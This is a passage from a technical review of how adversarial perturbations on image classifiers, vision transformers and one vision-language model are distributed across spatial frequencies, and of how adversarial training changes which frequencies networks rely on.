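Other studies found results in the same direction. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) used PGD with a frequency filter and found transformers more robust than convolutional networks to high-frequency perturbations. Hybrids with added convolutional blocks lost some of that advantage. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) filtered attacked CIFAR-10 images before classifying them. The low- and mid-frequency parts of the images were enough on their own to reduce accuracy for three transformers, but not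 for convolutional networks.

Comparisons between architectures are therefore sensitive to the choice of attack. If ordinary gradient attacks favour high frequencies, they can make transformers look more robust than they are, because transformers resist high-frequency perturbations better than convolutional networks do. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) raises this objection to earlier claims that transformers are more robust. When the attack could directly alter the magnitude and phase of an image's Fourier components, transformers tended to be more vulnerable than convolutional networks.

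### A vision-language model at 8/255

Many current systems join an image encoder, typically a transformer, to a language model that answers questions about the picture. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a vision-language model depends mainly on low frequencies. They attacked Qwen3-VL-2B on 400 multiple-choice questions from SEED-Bench, using PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They projected the perturbation into the chosen frequency band after the sign step rather than before it, which limits the leakage that affects F-PGD.

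| Attack | Success rate | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| All frequencies | 81.25% | 95.25% |
| Low frequencies only | 79.00% | 95.50% |
| High frequencies only | 82.25% | 94.75% |

The low- and high-frequency success rates differ by 13 images out of 400, which could be due to chance. Wani and colleagues conclude that the model is sensitive across frequencies. The result does show that the vision-language model can't ignore perturbations in either half of the spectrum, but a perturbation budget of 8/255 is poorly suited to testing whether it is equally sensitive to both.

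A large attack budget can hide a large difference in margin between frequency bands. In the Gaussian example, the low-frequency margin was ten times the high-frequency one, but an attacker whose budget exceeded both would succeed equally often in either band. In Wani and colleagues' test, about 95% of answers changed under every attack, which left little room for a difference to show. The budget was twice the 4/255 that Maiya and colleagues used for ImageNet, and Wani and colleagues report no band-limited attack with a smaller one.

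Their experiment with random noise did use smaller amounts, from 1/255 to 16/255, but the results are hard to explain. Low-frequency, high-frequency and unfiltered noise each changed about half of the answers. Rotating the image by 30 degrees changed 12.2% of answers on the same benchmark, and Gaussian noise changed 2.9% in a small supplementary test on other images. Barely visible noise was therefore about four times as disruptive as a rotation. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the noise results are weak evidence for equal sensitivity. They also suggest that many of the answers that changed under PGD might have changed under random noise.

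Repeating the attack at 1/255 or 0.5/255 would show whether one band fails first. Finding the smallest successful perturbation in each band for every image, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did for classifiers, would be better because that measurement has no ceiling.

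## How attack families differ in frequency content

The frequencies in a perturbation depend on what the attacker may change, as well as on the data set and the network. An attack limited only by how much it can change each pixel value can use any mixture of frequencies. When an attack may only recolour an image or bend it slightly, much of the perturbation's spectrum comes from the image.

### Norm-bounded attacks with no frequency limit

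PGD and AutoAttack raise the classifier's loss while keeping the perturbation's ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm within a fixed limit. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation, measured in ℓ2 norm, that causes an error.

In the ℓ∞ version of PGD, the sign step moves some of a smooth wave's energy to higher frequencies, but real gradients look more like noise than like a single wave. If the gradient values follow a bell curve and two pixels have correlation ρ, their signs have correlation

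(2/π) · arcsin ρ = (2/π) · (ρ + ρ³/6 + …).

The first term has the same spectrum as the gradient and carries 2/π (64%) of the energy. The other 36% has a broader spectrum, which extends to three times the gradient's highest frequency and beyond. Taking the sign therefore adds fine detail to a smooth gradient but leaves a gradient that resembles white noise white. In practice, repeated steps and clipping complicate this.

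*Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2022) lists the size of each attack's whole perturbation and the size of its low-frequency part, which is what remains after averaging every 2×2 block of pixels. Several of the ImageNet figures exceed 12.2, the largest ℓ2 norm possible at 8/255, so they must be squared norms, or energies. Dividing the second figure by the first therefore gives the share of energy at low frequencies. White noise would score 25%, because the low-frequency part covers a quarter of all coefficients.

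| Attack | Size limit | ℓ2 size on ImageNet | Low-frequency share, CIFAR-10 | Low-frequency share, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 7.4 | 27% | 32% |
| Basic iterative method | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 5.2 | 27% | 42% |
| AutoAttack | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 8.5 | 32% | 43% |
| Carlini–Wagner | none, minimises ℓ2 | 1.2 | 28% | 44% |

On CIFAR-10, the perturbations from all four attacks are close to white noise. On ImageNet, they are weighted towards low frequencies, as the gradient maps of Maiya and colleagues would suggest, although more than half of their energy still lies outside the low band.

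The gap between PGD and the basic iterative method on ImageNet probably arises because PGD starts from random noise inside the allowed set. Both methods take the same kind of step, but with only ten steps of 1/255, much of PGD's starting noise survives. This noise roughly doubles the energy and pulls the share towards 25%. Some of a PGD attack's apparent spectrum may therefore be leftover noise that does nothing to fool the classifier.

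A perturbation's frequency content also depends on the attacked model and how it was trained. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (Amerehi and Healy, 2025) shows perturbations of an ImageNet picture that are mainly high-frequency for ResNet-50 and mid-to-low-frequency for two transformers, whether the attack alters pixels, amplitudes or phases. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) reports that perturbations computed on an adversarially trained ImageNet model had more low-frequency energy than those computed on an ordinary one.

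Published energy shares also depend on whether researchers sum or average the power at frequencies equally far from zero. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) divides the spectrum of ImageNet perturbations into octaves, the highest running from 56 to 112 cycles per image, and averages the power at each distance before computing shares. With averaging, white noise has half its energy in the top octave, compared with three quarters when the power is summed.

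### Attacks confined to low frequencies

Guo and colleagues keep the usual attack objective but let the attacker change only the lowest-frequency DCT coefficients, a fraction r of the range in each direction, so the perturbation's spectrum is zero above the cut-off. With r = 1/8, the attacker could change only 2,352 of an ImageNet image's 150,528 coefficients, yet the Carlini–Wagner attack still succeeded on every image. The average perturbation had 2.5 times the energy of an unrestricted one, or 1.6 times its ℓ2 size. For a linear classifier whose gradient had a white-noise spectrum, the same restriction would have multiplied the energy by 64. The success rate fell to 95.5% at r = 1/16 and 56.0% at r = 1/32.

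Restricting perturbations to low frequencies helps most when the attacker can't compute gradients. The boundary attack uses only the classifier's decisions. It starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it towards the original by trying random changes and keeping those that preserve the error. Guo and colleagues drew these changes from the low-frequency coefficients and chose r separately for each image. The median number of queries needed to reach an ℓ2 size of 12.27 fell from 4,020 to 1,128. The restriction also helped a second method, which estimates the gradient from the classifier's scores. The median number of queries it needed to force a chosen wrong class, with an ℓ∞ cap of 0.03 (about 8/255), fell from 22,389 to 12,444. Random low-frequency noise fools an ImageNet classifier more often than random pixel noise of the same ℓ2 size, so fewer of the attacker's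 guesses fail.

A smaller search space might have produced the same saving at any frequency. Sharma and colleagues tested this with gradient-based attacks on equally large sets of low, middle, high and randomly chosen DCT coefficients. The attacks had an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255, or 32/255 when they had to produce a particular wrong class. According to a summary by RBC Borealis, the institute where they did the work, only the low-frequency set made the attack more effective, and only against defended models.

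That is compatible with the savings Guo and colleagues reported on an undefended network. Narrowing the search helps an attacker who has to guess, because more of the guesses work in the narrower space, but it saves little for an attacker with the gradient, who already knows which direction to take.

Low-frequency attacks do not have to choose DCT coefficients directly. Kassis and colleagues, for example, optimise filters that they apply to the image.

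### Attacks pushed into high frequencies

Luo and colleagues built an attack that avoids low frequencies to stay unseen. It makes the network's internal representation of the image less like that of the original and more like that of the most dissimilar image in the same batch. A second term in the objective penalises any change to the averages of 2×2 pixel blocks, so the attack is penalised for brightening a whole block but not for raising two of its pixels and lowering the other two by the same amount.

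On ImageNet, the penalty reduced the low-frequency share from 45% to about 3%. The attack still succeeded on 98.0% of images, compared with 98.6% without the penalty. The attack has no fixed norm cap, but the perturbations were small, with a typical ℓ2 size of 1.3 and a largest pixel change of about 0.01. They were concentrated along edges and in textured areas. An attacker with full access to this network can therefore succeed with almost no low-frequency energy, even though ordinary attacks on it put much of their energy there.

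### Attacks that remove detail

*AdvDrop* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) attacks an image by discarding information, much as JPEG compression does. It splits the image into 8×8 blocks, takes the DCT of each and rounds every coefficient to a multiple of a step size. The attack optimises the step sizes, one for each of the 64 frequencies. Every step size starts at 1, and a cap on how far it may rise (20, 60 or 100 in the tests) replaces a limit on pixel values. Ordinary rounding has no useful derivative, so the attack uses a smooth curve that gradually sharpens into a staircase. With a cap of 20, it fooled ResNet-50 on 98.55% of ImageNet images.

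With a step size of 20, rounding turns a coefficient of 203 into 200 and a coefficient of 7 into 0. The large coefficient loses about 1% of its value and the small one disappears. Natural images have their large coefficients at low frequencies and their small ones at high frequencies, so rounding removes a larger proportion of the fine detail. Because zero is always one of the available multiples, rounding also cannot change a coefficient by more than its own size, a limit that PGD does not have.

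Duan and colleagues report that AdvDrop tends to drop more high-frequency than low-frequency information. Luo and colleagues report that 38% of its perturbation's energy is in the low-frequency part on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with an ℓ2 size of 3.9 on ImageNet. The other 62% lies outside that band, which agrees with Duan and colleagues' finding. But the perturbation is smoother than white noise, because images have little fine detail for AdvDrop to remove.

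### Colour and lighting changes

A recolouring attack applies one function to every pixel, so two pixels of the same colour always change in the same way. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) introduced ReColorAdv, in which the attacker optimises the function's values on a grid of colours and interpolates between them. Each of the red, green and blue values may move by up to 0.1 (about 25/255), three times the usual ℓ∞ budget. A penalty encourages similar colours to move together. In a colour space closer to human perception, with a limit of 0.06 per dimension, the attack reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 92.2% to 3.0%. The accuracy of a network that first converted images to black and white still fell to 4.1%, so changes in brightness alone are enough to fool a network.

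Laidlaw and Feizi measured how different the images look, not their spectra, but the attack's construction allows an estimate of the perturbation's spectrum. If the attack brightens every pixel by 10%, the perturbation is one tenth of the image, so its spectrum has the same shape as the image's. Adding a constant to every pixel affects only frequency zero. A colour function that changes similar shades by similar amounts behaves like a mixture of these two cases, so its perturbation should have roughly the spectrum of a photograph, with most of the energy in smooth regions and some at the edges of objects. A function that changes similar shades by very different amounts would add finer detail, but the smoothness penalty discourages this.

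The related attack ACE (Adversarial Color Enhancement) optimises a colour filter for the whole image. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) compared its spectrum with that of an ℓ∞ attack. ACE's perturbation was a consistent low-frequency colour shift, while the ℓ∞ attack had its energy at higher frequencies. The comparison is visual, so it supports ranking the two attacks by frequency but not a particular percentage. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) provides indirect evidence from an attack that adjusts each colour channel with a 64-piece brightness curve. The altered images still fooled the classifier after a low-pass filter, so enough of the perturbation must have been at low frequencies to cause the error.

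### Small warps and the shifted edge

Geometric attacks move pixels instead of recolouring them. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) presents StAdv, which optimises a displacement for each pixel and interpolates values between pixels. Its objective penalises differences between neighbouring displacements, which keeps the warp smooth, but doesn't cap changes in pixel value. On CIFAR-10, StAdv succeeded on 99.56% of images against one network and 98.84% against another. The displacement fields shown in the paper are locally smooth and hard to notice.

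A smooth warp does not imply a smooth perturbation. Take a 32×32 image that is black on the left and white on the right, and move the boundary one pixel to the right. The picture means the same as before, and the displacement is perfectly smooth, since everything moves by the same amount. Yet the pixel difference is a single column that changed from white to black. On one row around the boundary it looks like this:

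| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shifted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Fourier transform of a single spike has equal power at every frequency, so 53% of the perturbation's energy lies between 8 and 16 cycles across the 32 pixels. Excluding average brightness, only 4% of the original edge's energy lies in that range. The perturbation's largest pixel change is 32 times the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and its ℓ2 size is about 9.8, or about twenty times the common budget of 0.5.

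The same holds for photographs. Shifting an image of width W sideways by one pixel gives a difference whose power at horizontal frequency u is the image's own power multiplied by

4 · sin²(πu/W).

On a 32-pixel image, this factor rises about a hundredfold from 1 to 16 cycles, while the power of a natural image falls 256-fold. The two changes nearly cancel, so the perturbation is close to white noise along the direction of the shift. This is only an estimate for StAdv, because its displacements vary across the image. Xie and colleagues found that StAdv and four other attacks form separate clusters in frequency features, but one can't tell from the clusters which frequencies hold the energy.

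Larger movements produce smoother perturbations. If the black-and-white boundary moves by eight pixels instead of one, the perturbation is a broad bar, and its share between 8 and 16 cycles drops from 53% to about 4%. Two geometric edits can therefore preserve an image's meaning equally well but have very different spectra.

"Semantic" describes how an attack changes a picture's content, while "low-frequency" describes the pixel difference. A colour shift is usually both. A one-pixel warp is semantic, but its pixel difference has a strong high-frequency component. Guo and colleagues' attack is low-frequency, but its smooth patches of colour don't correspond to any plausible change in the scene.

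### Procedural noise and generated images

Procedural noise comes from a formula with a few adjustable parameters, which set its spectrum in advance. A common example is Perlin noise, which computer artists use to draw clouds and marble. An attacker tunes the parameters, often by trial and error, and adds the resulting pattern under an ℓ∞ cap. Perlin noise usually combines several layers, each with twice the frequency and half the amplitude of the one before. With four layers, about 75% of the energy is in the coarsest. Whether that layer is low-frequency depends on the size of its features, which the attacker also chooses. Clipping the pattern to the cap adds some finer detail.

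Attacks can also use a generative model to keep the result close to the realistic images that the model can produce. Xie and colleagues describe two such methods based on diffusion models. AdvDiff pushes the image towards a wrong class while the model is generating it, and ACA searches among the model's realistic outputs. Neither was among the five attacks whose frequency features they compared. An image generated from pure noise has no original to subtract, so the perturbation and its spectrum are undefined. Two studies measured the difference between edited photographs and their originals.

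In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) change the compressed code that the image generator Stable Diffusion uses to represent a picture, then decode the altered code into an image. A penalty discourages pixel changes above 16/255 without forbidding them. The perturbations had most of their energy at low frequencies, which Shaar and colleagues attribute to the decoder. But blurring the changes to the code every ten steps also favours low frequencies, as does optimising the image to survive random resizing, which weakens fine detail.

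*StyleAT* (2026) measured how much of the perturbation's energy remained outside a growing frequency radius. This energy fell quickly for BoundStyle, an attack that edits faces with a generative model, so most of the change was at low frequencies. The attack's main directions corresponded to ageing, lighting, smoother skin, head pose and face width. Several of these move edges, but the perturbation was still mostly smooth. The eight-pixel shift suggests that this is because edits that move a feature by many pixels change broad areas.

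### Visibility

Human vision is most sensitive to contrast at intermediate frequencies and much less sensitive to very fine detail. Where a perturbation falls in that range depends on the display size and viewing distance. Texture also hides fine changes that would be visible against a clear sky. Luo and colleagues' ImageNet attack uses both the low sensitivity to fine detail and the masking by texture. It scored 3.90 on FID, which measures how far a set of images departs from the originals (lower is better), while PGD at 8/255 scored 45.51. The comparison favours their attack because its perturbations were more than five times smaller in ℓ2 norm. Removing the high-frequency constraint raised the score only to 4.63, so most of the advantage over PGD came from other parts of the method.

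Sharma and colleagues found that low-frequency changes are easier to see than unrestricted ones of the same ℓ∞ size, 16/255. But Laidlaw and Feizi allow colour changes of about 25/255 and describe the results as almost indistinguishable from the originals.

The two results differ because of where the changes fall. A colour function changes all pixels of one shade together, so shading and object boundaries remain intact. A low-frequency DCT pattern doesn't follow those boundaries and can leave a blotch that runs from a person's face into the wall behind. Frequency affects visibility, but two smooth perturbations of similar size can look very different depending on how well they follow the shading and boundaries in the image.

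### Transfer between models

An attacker without access to the target can compute a perturbation on another network, called a surrogate, and hope that it transfers. Low-frequency perturbations might transfer better because many architectures rely on coarse shapes but vary more in their use of fine texture, and because smooth changes survive resizing and compression better.

Recent attacks fit this idea. Compared with an earlier method, *TESSER* (2025) improved transfer from vision transformers while lowering the perturbations' high-frequency energy ratio by 6–16%. Shaar and colleagues computed attacks on ResNet-50 with their soft limit of 16/255 and tested them on other networks. These attacks fooled four transformer-based targets 86.5% of the time on average, against 72.8% for the best earlier attack. On every other convolutional network tested, the earlier attack P2FA did slightly better.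 The gain was specific to transformers, which fits the evidence that they are relatively sensitive to low frequencies.

These attacks differ from competing attacks in more than frequency, so smoothness may not have caused the improvement. Sharma and colleagues' experiment is a better test of frequency's effect because it changed only the allowed frequencies. According to RBC Borealis, low-frequency perturbations transferred better to defended models but not between undefended ones.

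High-frequency information can also help attacks transfer. In *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) added noise to the high frequencies of the images that their attack uses to choose which internal features to target. This improved transfer to all seven test networks, and disturbing a wider range of frequencies helped more. The noise affected the choice of features but did not restrict the final perturbation to high frequencies. More direct evidence comes from the 2022 attack that avoids low frequencies. At an ℓ∞ cap of 10/255, perturbations computed on a CIFAR-10 network fooled an ImageNet ResNet-18 on 17.66% of images, compared with 9.18% for Gaussian noise. High-frequency perturbations can therefore transfer even between networks trained on different data sets, though most failed in this test.

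## What adversarial training does to frequency sensitivity

Ordinary training can leave a classifier dependent on detail so faint that a very small perturbation reverses it. Adversarial training penalizes this dependence because it computes the loss on images that have already been attacked. Which frequencies the classifier learns to rely on less depends on how strong the images are at each frequency and how large a perturbation the training attack may use.

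### How worst-case training discounts weak features

For a linear classifier with score w · x, the most damaging perturbation of ℓ2 size ε lowers the correct class's score by ε‖w‖₂. Under an ℓ∞ cap, the score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute pixel weights. A neural network is not linear, but over a small enough perturbation its loss nearly is, so

max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL(x)‖₂.

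Lowering the left-hand side requires lowering both the ordinary loss and the input gradient. Weighting a feature heavily increases the gradient term, so it helps only if the feature carries more evidence than the attacker can remove.

In the two-frequency Gaussian example, μ = σ = 1 at the low frequency and μ = σ = 0.1 at the high one, so ordinary training gives weights of 1 and 10. Adversarial training against an attacker who can move every image by an ℓ2 distance of up to β changes these weights.

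Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, solved this problem for Gaussian classes in general. They prove that the best defence is still a linear classifier, and that the best attack shifts all images of a class by the same vector z towards the other class. The class means shrink from ±μ to ±(μ − z), so the best weights become (μₖ − zₖ)/σₖ² instead of μₖ/σₖ². The attacker picks the z that leaves the classes hardest to separate, which is the one that minimises

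Σₖ (μₖ − zₖ)² / σₖ²  subject to  Σₖ zₖ² ≤ β².

Solving this with a Lagrange multiplier gives

wₖ ∝ μₖ / (σₖ² + κ),

where κ is zero without an attacker and grows with β. The attacker in effect adds the same variance κ at every frequency. That matters little next to a variance of 1 and a great deal next to a variance of 0.01.

| Training radius β | κ | High-frequency weight ÷ low-frequency weight | High-frequency share of squared weights | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy at attack radius 0.2 |
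|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 99% | 92% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.056 | 1.6 | 72% | 87% | 78% |
| 0.2 | 0.213 | 0.54 | 23% | 85% | 80% |

We can check the last row by computing the attacker's best shift. At β = 0.2 this is z = (0.176, 0.096), which has length 0.2 and reduces the high-frequency mean from 0.1 to 0.004. Each class mean is then 0.826 standard deviations from the boundary, which gives 80% accuracy. Computing the accuracy directly from the weights gives the same figure, as the theorem of Bhagoji and colleagues implies.

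Adversarial training also shifts the easier target from the high-frequency band to the low-frequency band. For an image at its class mean, the low- and high-frequency margins are 2 and 0.2 under ordinary training, and 1.05 and 1.94 after adversarial training at β = 0.2. The low-frequency margin falls because the classifier now uses little other evidence that could offset a misleading low-frequency coefficient.

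The same formula describes training on noisy images. Adding white noise of variance κ to the data raises each variance from σₖ² to σₖ² + κ, so the best classifier for the noisy data has the weights in the table. In this model, adversarial training and noise training differ only in how one sets κ.

The shift towards low frequencies occurs because an ℓ2 budget counts changes at all frequencies equally, although natural images vary far more at low frequencies than at high ones. Bhagoji and colleagues show that if the budget instead measured each change relative to the data's spread, the same classifier would be best at every attack size. In the example, the weights would stay at 1 and 10. They also work out an ℓ∞ case with equal variances, where the attacker can erase any feature whose mean is smaller than the cap. The ℓ2 attacker in the table only shrinks such features.

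### Noise, fog and contrast

In 2019, Yin and colleagues made the first broad measurements on real networks. They compared ordinary training, training with Gaussian noise and adversarial training on CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test images with common corruptions at five levels of severity. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five levels.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise training | Adversarial training |
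|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.26% | 93.69% | 87.25% |
| Impulse noise | 54.28% | 83.08% | 68.81% |
| Shot noise | 67.73% | 92.33% | 82.75% |
| Glass blur | 56.77% | 80.46% | 80.17% |
| Fog | 89.97% | 71.94% | 72.63% |
| Contrast change | 82.25% | 57.03% | 77.00% |

Noise and blur mostly affect high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes mostly affect low ones, so the gains and losses match the Gaussian model's predictions. The loss on contrast is weaker evidence than the loss on fog. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 9 points on clean images but only 5 on contrast-changed ones, so the contrast change itself did less harm after adversarial training. Fog lowered accuracy relative to clean images by 6 points in the ordinary network and 15 in the adversarially trained one.

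Corruptions differ in more than frequency, so Yin and colleagues also added single-frequency waves of fixed size to the images and recorded the error at each frequency. The waves had an ℓ2 norm of 4 in each colour channel, which changes a typical pixel value by about 32/255. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training reduced errors sharply at high frequencies but raised them slightly at the very lowest. When random noise of norm 8 was confined to the 3×3 lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the noise-trained and adversarially trained networks.

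Adversarial training also changed the spectrum of the PGD perturbations, which was evenly spread for the ordinary network but resembled that of natural images for the adversarially trained one.

Yin and colleagues then tried to fix the weakness to fog by training on noise with the same average spectrum as fog. Accuracy on the most severe fog instead fell from 74.29% to 46.26%, even though the network became more robust to low-frequency waves. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, which carry most of an image's content. The result also shows that a power spectrum does not fully describe a corruption. Real fog lightens the scene and flattens its contrast in a consistent way, whereas the noise had the same energy in random positions.

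Some later papers report only half of this result. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) cites Yin and colleagues as showing that randomly perturbing low-frequency components in training doesn't improve low-frequency robustness. That training did improve robustness to low-frequency waves, though not to fog.

More varied training images avoid much of the trade-off. Yin and colleagues trained a network with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, after removing its brightness and contrast operations. The network reached 94.63% accuracy on fog and 95.26% on contrast changes, and it also improved on noise. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) added wave patterns to a similar mixture and greatly reduced CIFAR-10 errors under single-wave perturbations at low, middle and high frequencies.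 Both results show that a network can become more robust to high-frequency noise without becoming less robust at low frequencies, though neither method is a defence against gradient attacks.

### The 2019 attacks with DCT masks

In the same year, Sharma and colleagues tested perturbations that were optimised against the network, unlike Yin and colleagues' waves and noise. Their main target was an ImageNet network used in the winning defences of a 2017 competition. It had been trained with ensemble adversarial training, which uses perturbations computed on other networks as well as on the one being trained. They attacked this network and an ordinary one, using masks that restricted the perturbation to certain DCT coefficients.

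Without a frequency mask, the attack worked much better on the ordinary network than on the defended one, but when restricted to low frequencies it worked about equally well on both. The four leading competition defences, which process the image before passing it to the defended network, gave almost no extra protection against low-frequency perturbations. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the robustness of these ImageNet defences depended on the attacks being high-frequency.

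On CIFAR-10, they found no such weakness in the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues when they attacked it with a budget of 8/255, using only the lowest-frequency coefficients in each direction.

| DCT coefficients the attack may use | Share of all coefficients | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 32×32 (all) | 100% | 54.6% |
| 24×24 | 56% | 48.1% |
| 16×16 | 25% | 46.4% |
| 8×8 | 6% | 37.0% |
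| 4×4 | 1.6% | 26.5% |

The network already misclassified 12.9% of clean images, so the success rates probably include those errors. Restricting the attack to fewer frequency coefficients always weakened it, but the low-frequency quarter of the coefficients accounted for most of the attack's effect, and the lowest 1.6% accounted for a substantial part. This network, too, was therefore most sensitive at low frequencies.

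Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to CIFAR-10's small images, which lack a rich frequency spectrum. The training methods also differed, and that may matter more. Mądry and colleagues trained their network against a multi-step attack computed on the network itself. The ImageNet network had much weaker protection, since an unrestricted ten-step attack at 16/255 consistently succeeded against it. Its apparent robustness held mainly against single-step attacks and perturbations transferred from other networks.

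Later evidence supports this reading. In 2021, Maiya and colleagues used a multi-step method on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255 and found that adversarial training improved robustness across the whole spectrum. Low frequencies remained the easiest to attack, as they had been before training. The order reversed only on CIFAR-10, where low-frequency attacks did more damage after adversarial training. The equal vulnerability found in 2019 was therefore specific to one early training method.

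### Training against a single band

Sharma and colleagues left open whether low-frequency robustness is intrinsically hard to learn or the training attack rarely perturbs low frequencies. Maiya and colleagues tested this by confining the training attack to one part of the spectrum. They trained four models per data set, one for each quarter of the 64 DCT frequencies, and then 64 more, one for each frequency. They attacked each model at every frequency.

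On CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and ImageNet, models did well against perturbations at the frequencies they had trained on, including low ones. Networks can therefore learn to resist low-frequency perturbations when training includes enough of them. Maiya and colleagues present this result as contradicting Yin and colleagues. It contradicts the generalisation that others drew from the fog experiment, but agrees with that experiment's single-wave measurements.

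Models trained against middle- or high-frequency perturbations also resisted a fairly broad range of other frequencies, while low-frequency training gave narrower protection. The sign step may explain part of this difference. It adds odd multiples of the perturbation's frequency, and on a pixel grid the odd multiples of a high frequency wrap around to lower ones. A model nominally trained on one high frequency may therefore also be trained on several others.

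Maiya and colleagues next varied the balance between bands. They computed the sign of the gradient separately for the low half (frequencies 0–31) and the high half (32–63) and combined the two as

δ = λ · α · sign(low-frequency gradient) + (1 − λ) · α · sign(high-frequency gradient).

Maiya and colleagues trained ten models per data set with different values of λ, where values near 1 concentrate training on low-frequency perturbations. They measured accuracy on clean images and under an attack without a frequency limit. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, raising λ increased robust accuracy and reduced clean accuracy. On ImageNet, robust accuracy then dropped steeply at λ = 0.9, which they attribute to training that neglected frequencies 32–48. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose at first and fell steeply at high λ, because training gave almost no protection at high frequencies, where ordinary CIFAR-10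 models are vulnerable.

The Gaussian example behaves like CIFAR-10 here. If the training attacker may change only the low-frequency coefficient, by up to 0.2, the best weights are 0.8 and 10. Accuracy without an attack stays at 92%, but an unrestricted attack of radius 0.2 leaves only 44%. If the attacker may change only the high-frequency coefficient, the classifier drops that coefficient. Accuracy without an attack falls to 84%, and the unrestricted attack leaves 79%. Training against attacks on the vulnerable high-frequency coefficient alone therefore produces nearly all of the robustness gain and clean-accuracy loss of full adversarial training.

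On ImageNet the low band is the vulnerable one, so the same exchange takes place in that band. This accounts for the opposite effects of λ on the two data sets. It also suggests that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is steepest in the bands where the network uses evidence that a small perturbation can reverse. In a second experiment, consistent with this, Maiya and colleagues gave each of four bands a different share of the perturbation budget. Favouring low frequencies gave results closest to standard adversarial training, and favouring high frequencies gave better clean accuracy on every data set except CIFAR-10.

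### A preference for low frequencies is not enough

If adversarial training moves a network towards low frequencies, training on blurred images might make it robust with less computation. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) tried this in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*. They trained one ResNet-18 in the ordinary way, one on images reduced to their lowest 16×16 Fourier frequencies, and one adversarially. They then tested all three on CIFAR-10 images with different amounts of detail removed.

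| Lowest frequencies kept in the test images | Ordinary | Trained on low frequencies | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 17.93% | 45.29% | 57.82% |
| 16×16 | 46.71% | 91.45% | 78.63% |
| 24×24 | 90.31% | 92.06% | 81.41% |
| 32×32 (all) | 94.43% | 92.03% | 81.98% |
| 32×32, under PGD at 8/255 | 0.00% | 0.05% | 51.69% |

The second and third networks both barely rely on the higher frequencies, but only the adversarially trained one resists the attack. The result was the same on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, where the network trained on low frequencies had no robust accuracy.

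The Gaussian formula explains why. A low-pass filter removes some coefficients and leaves the others unpenalised, so the network can still put its largest weights on the weakest remaining features. Many weak features remain because the power of a natural image falls about 64-fold between 1 and 8 cycles per image. Adversarial training penalises large weights on weak features both inside and outside the low band. Huang, Lin and colleagues add that the adversarially trained network extracts more from very coarse images (first row), and they interpret this as a greater reliance on shape than on texture.

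The low-frequency preference is also weaker on larger images. Keeping only the lowest 32×32 frequencies of 64×64 Tiny ImageNet images lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 46.64% to 32.18%. The adversarially trained network lost nearly a third of its correct answers, though the ordinary network's accuracy fell further.

*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (May 2026) also separates frequency preference from robustness. It compares networks trained with guidance from brain activity, which makes them somewhat more robust, with networks deliberately biased towards low frequencies. The biased networks shifted much further towards low frequencies but gained only modestly in robustness. Filtering the training images did not improve robustness or cleanly change which frequencies the networks used.

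Adversarial training changes the frequencies at which attacks succeed. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* gradually restored the frequencies of attacked CIFAR-10 images, from low to high. An ordinary convolutional network's accuracy rose to about 40%, then fell to zero as the perturbation's higher frequencies were restored. An adversarially trained network's accuracy on attacked images was already lower than on clean ones at low and middle frequencies, and it then levelled off at the network's robust accuracy. A low-pass filter would therefore remove little of the perturbation that harms this network.

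### Attempts to correct the bias

Since high frequencies carry useful class information, several groups have tried to make adversarially trained networks use more of it. *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2024) inserts a module after the first convolutional layer. The module uses a fixed high-pass filter to split the layer's features into high- and low-frequency parts, modifies the high-frequency part with a small three-layer network, and adds the two parts back together. An extra loss term keeps the network from relying too little on the high-frequency part.

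On CIFAR-10, the module raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.69% to 53.76% and clean accuracy from 85.17% to 85.89%. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose from 27.86% to 30.27%, and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger images, from 54.69% to 57.55%. Gains in both clean and robust accuracy suggest that standard adversarial training discards some high-frequency information that the model could have used safely.

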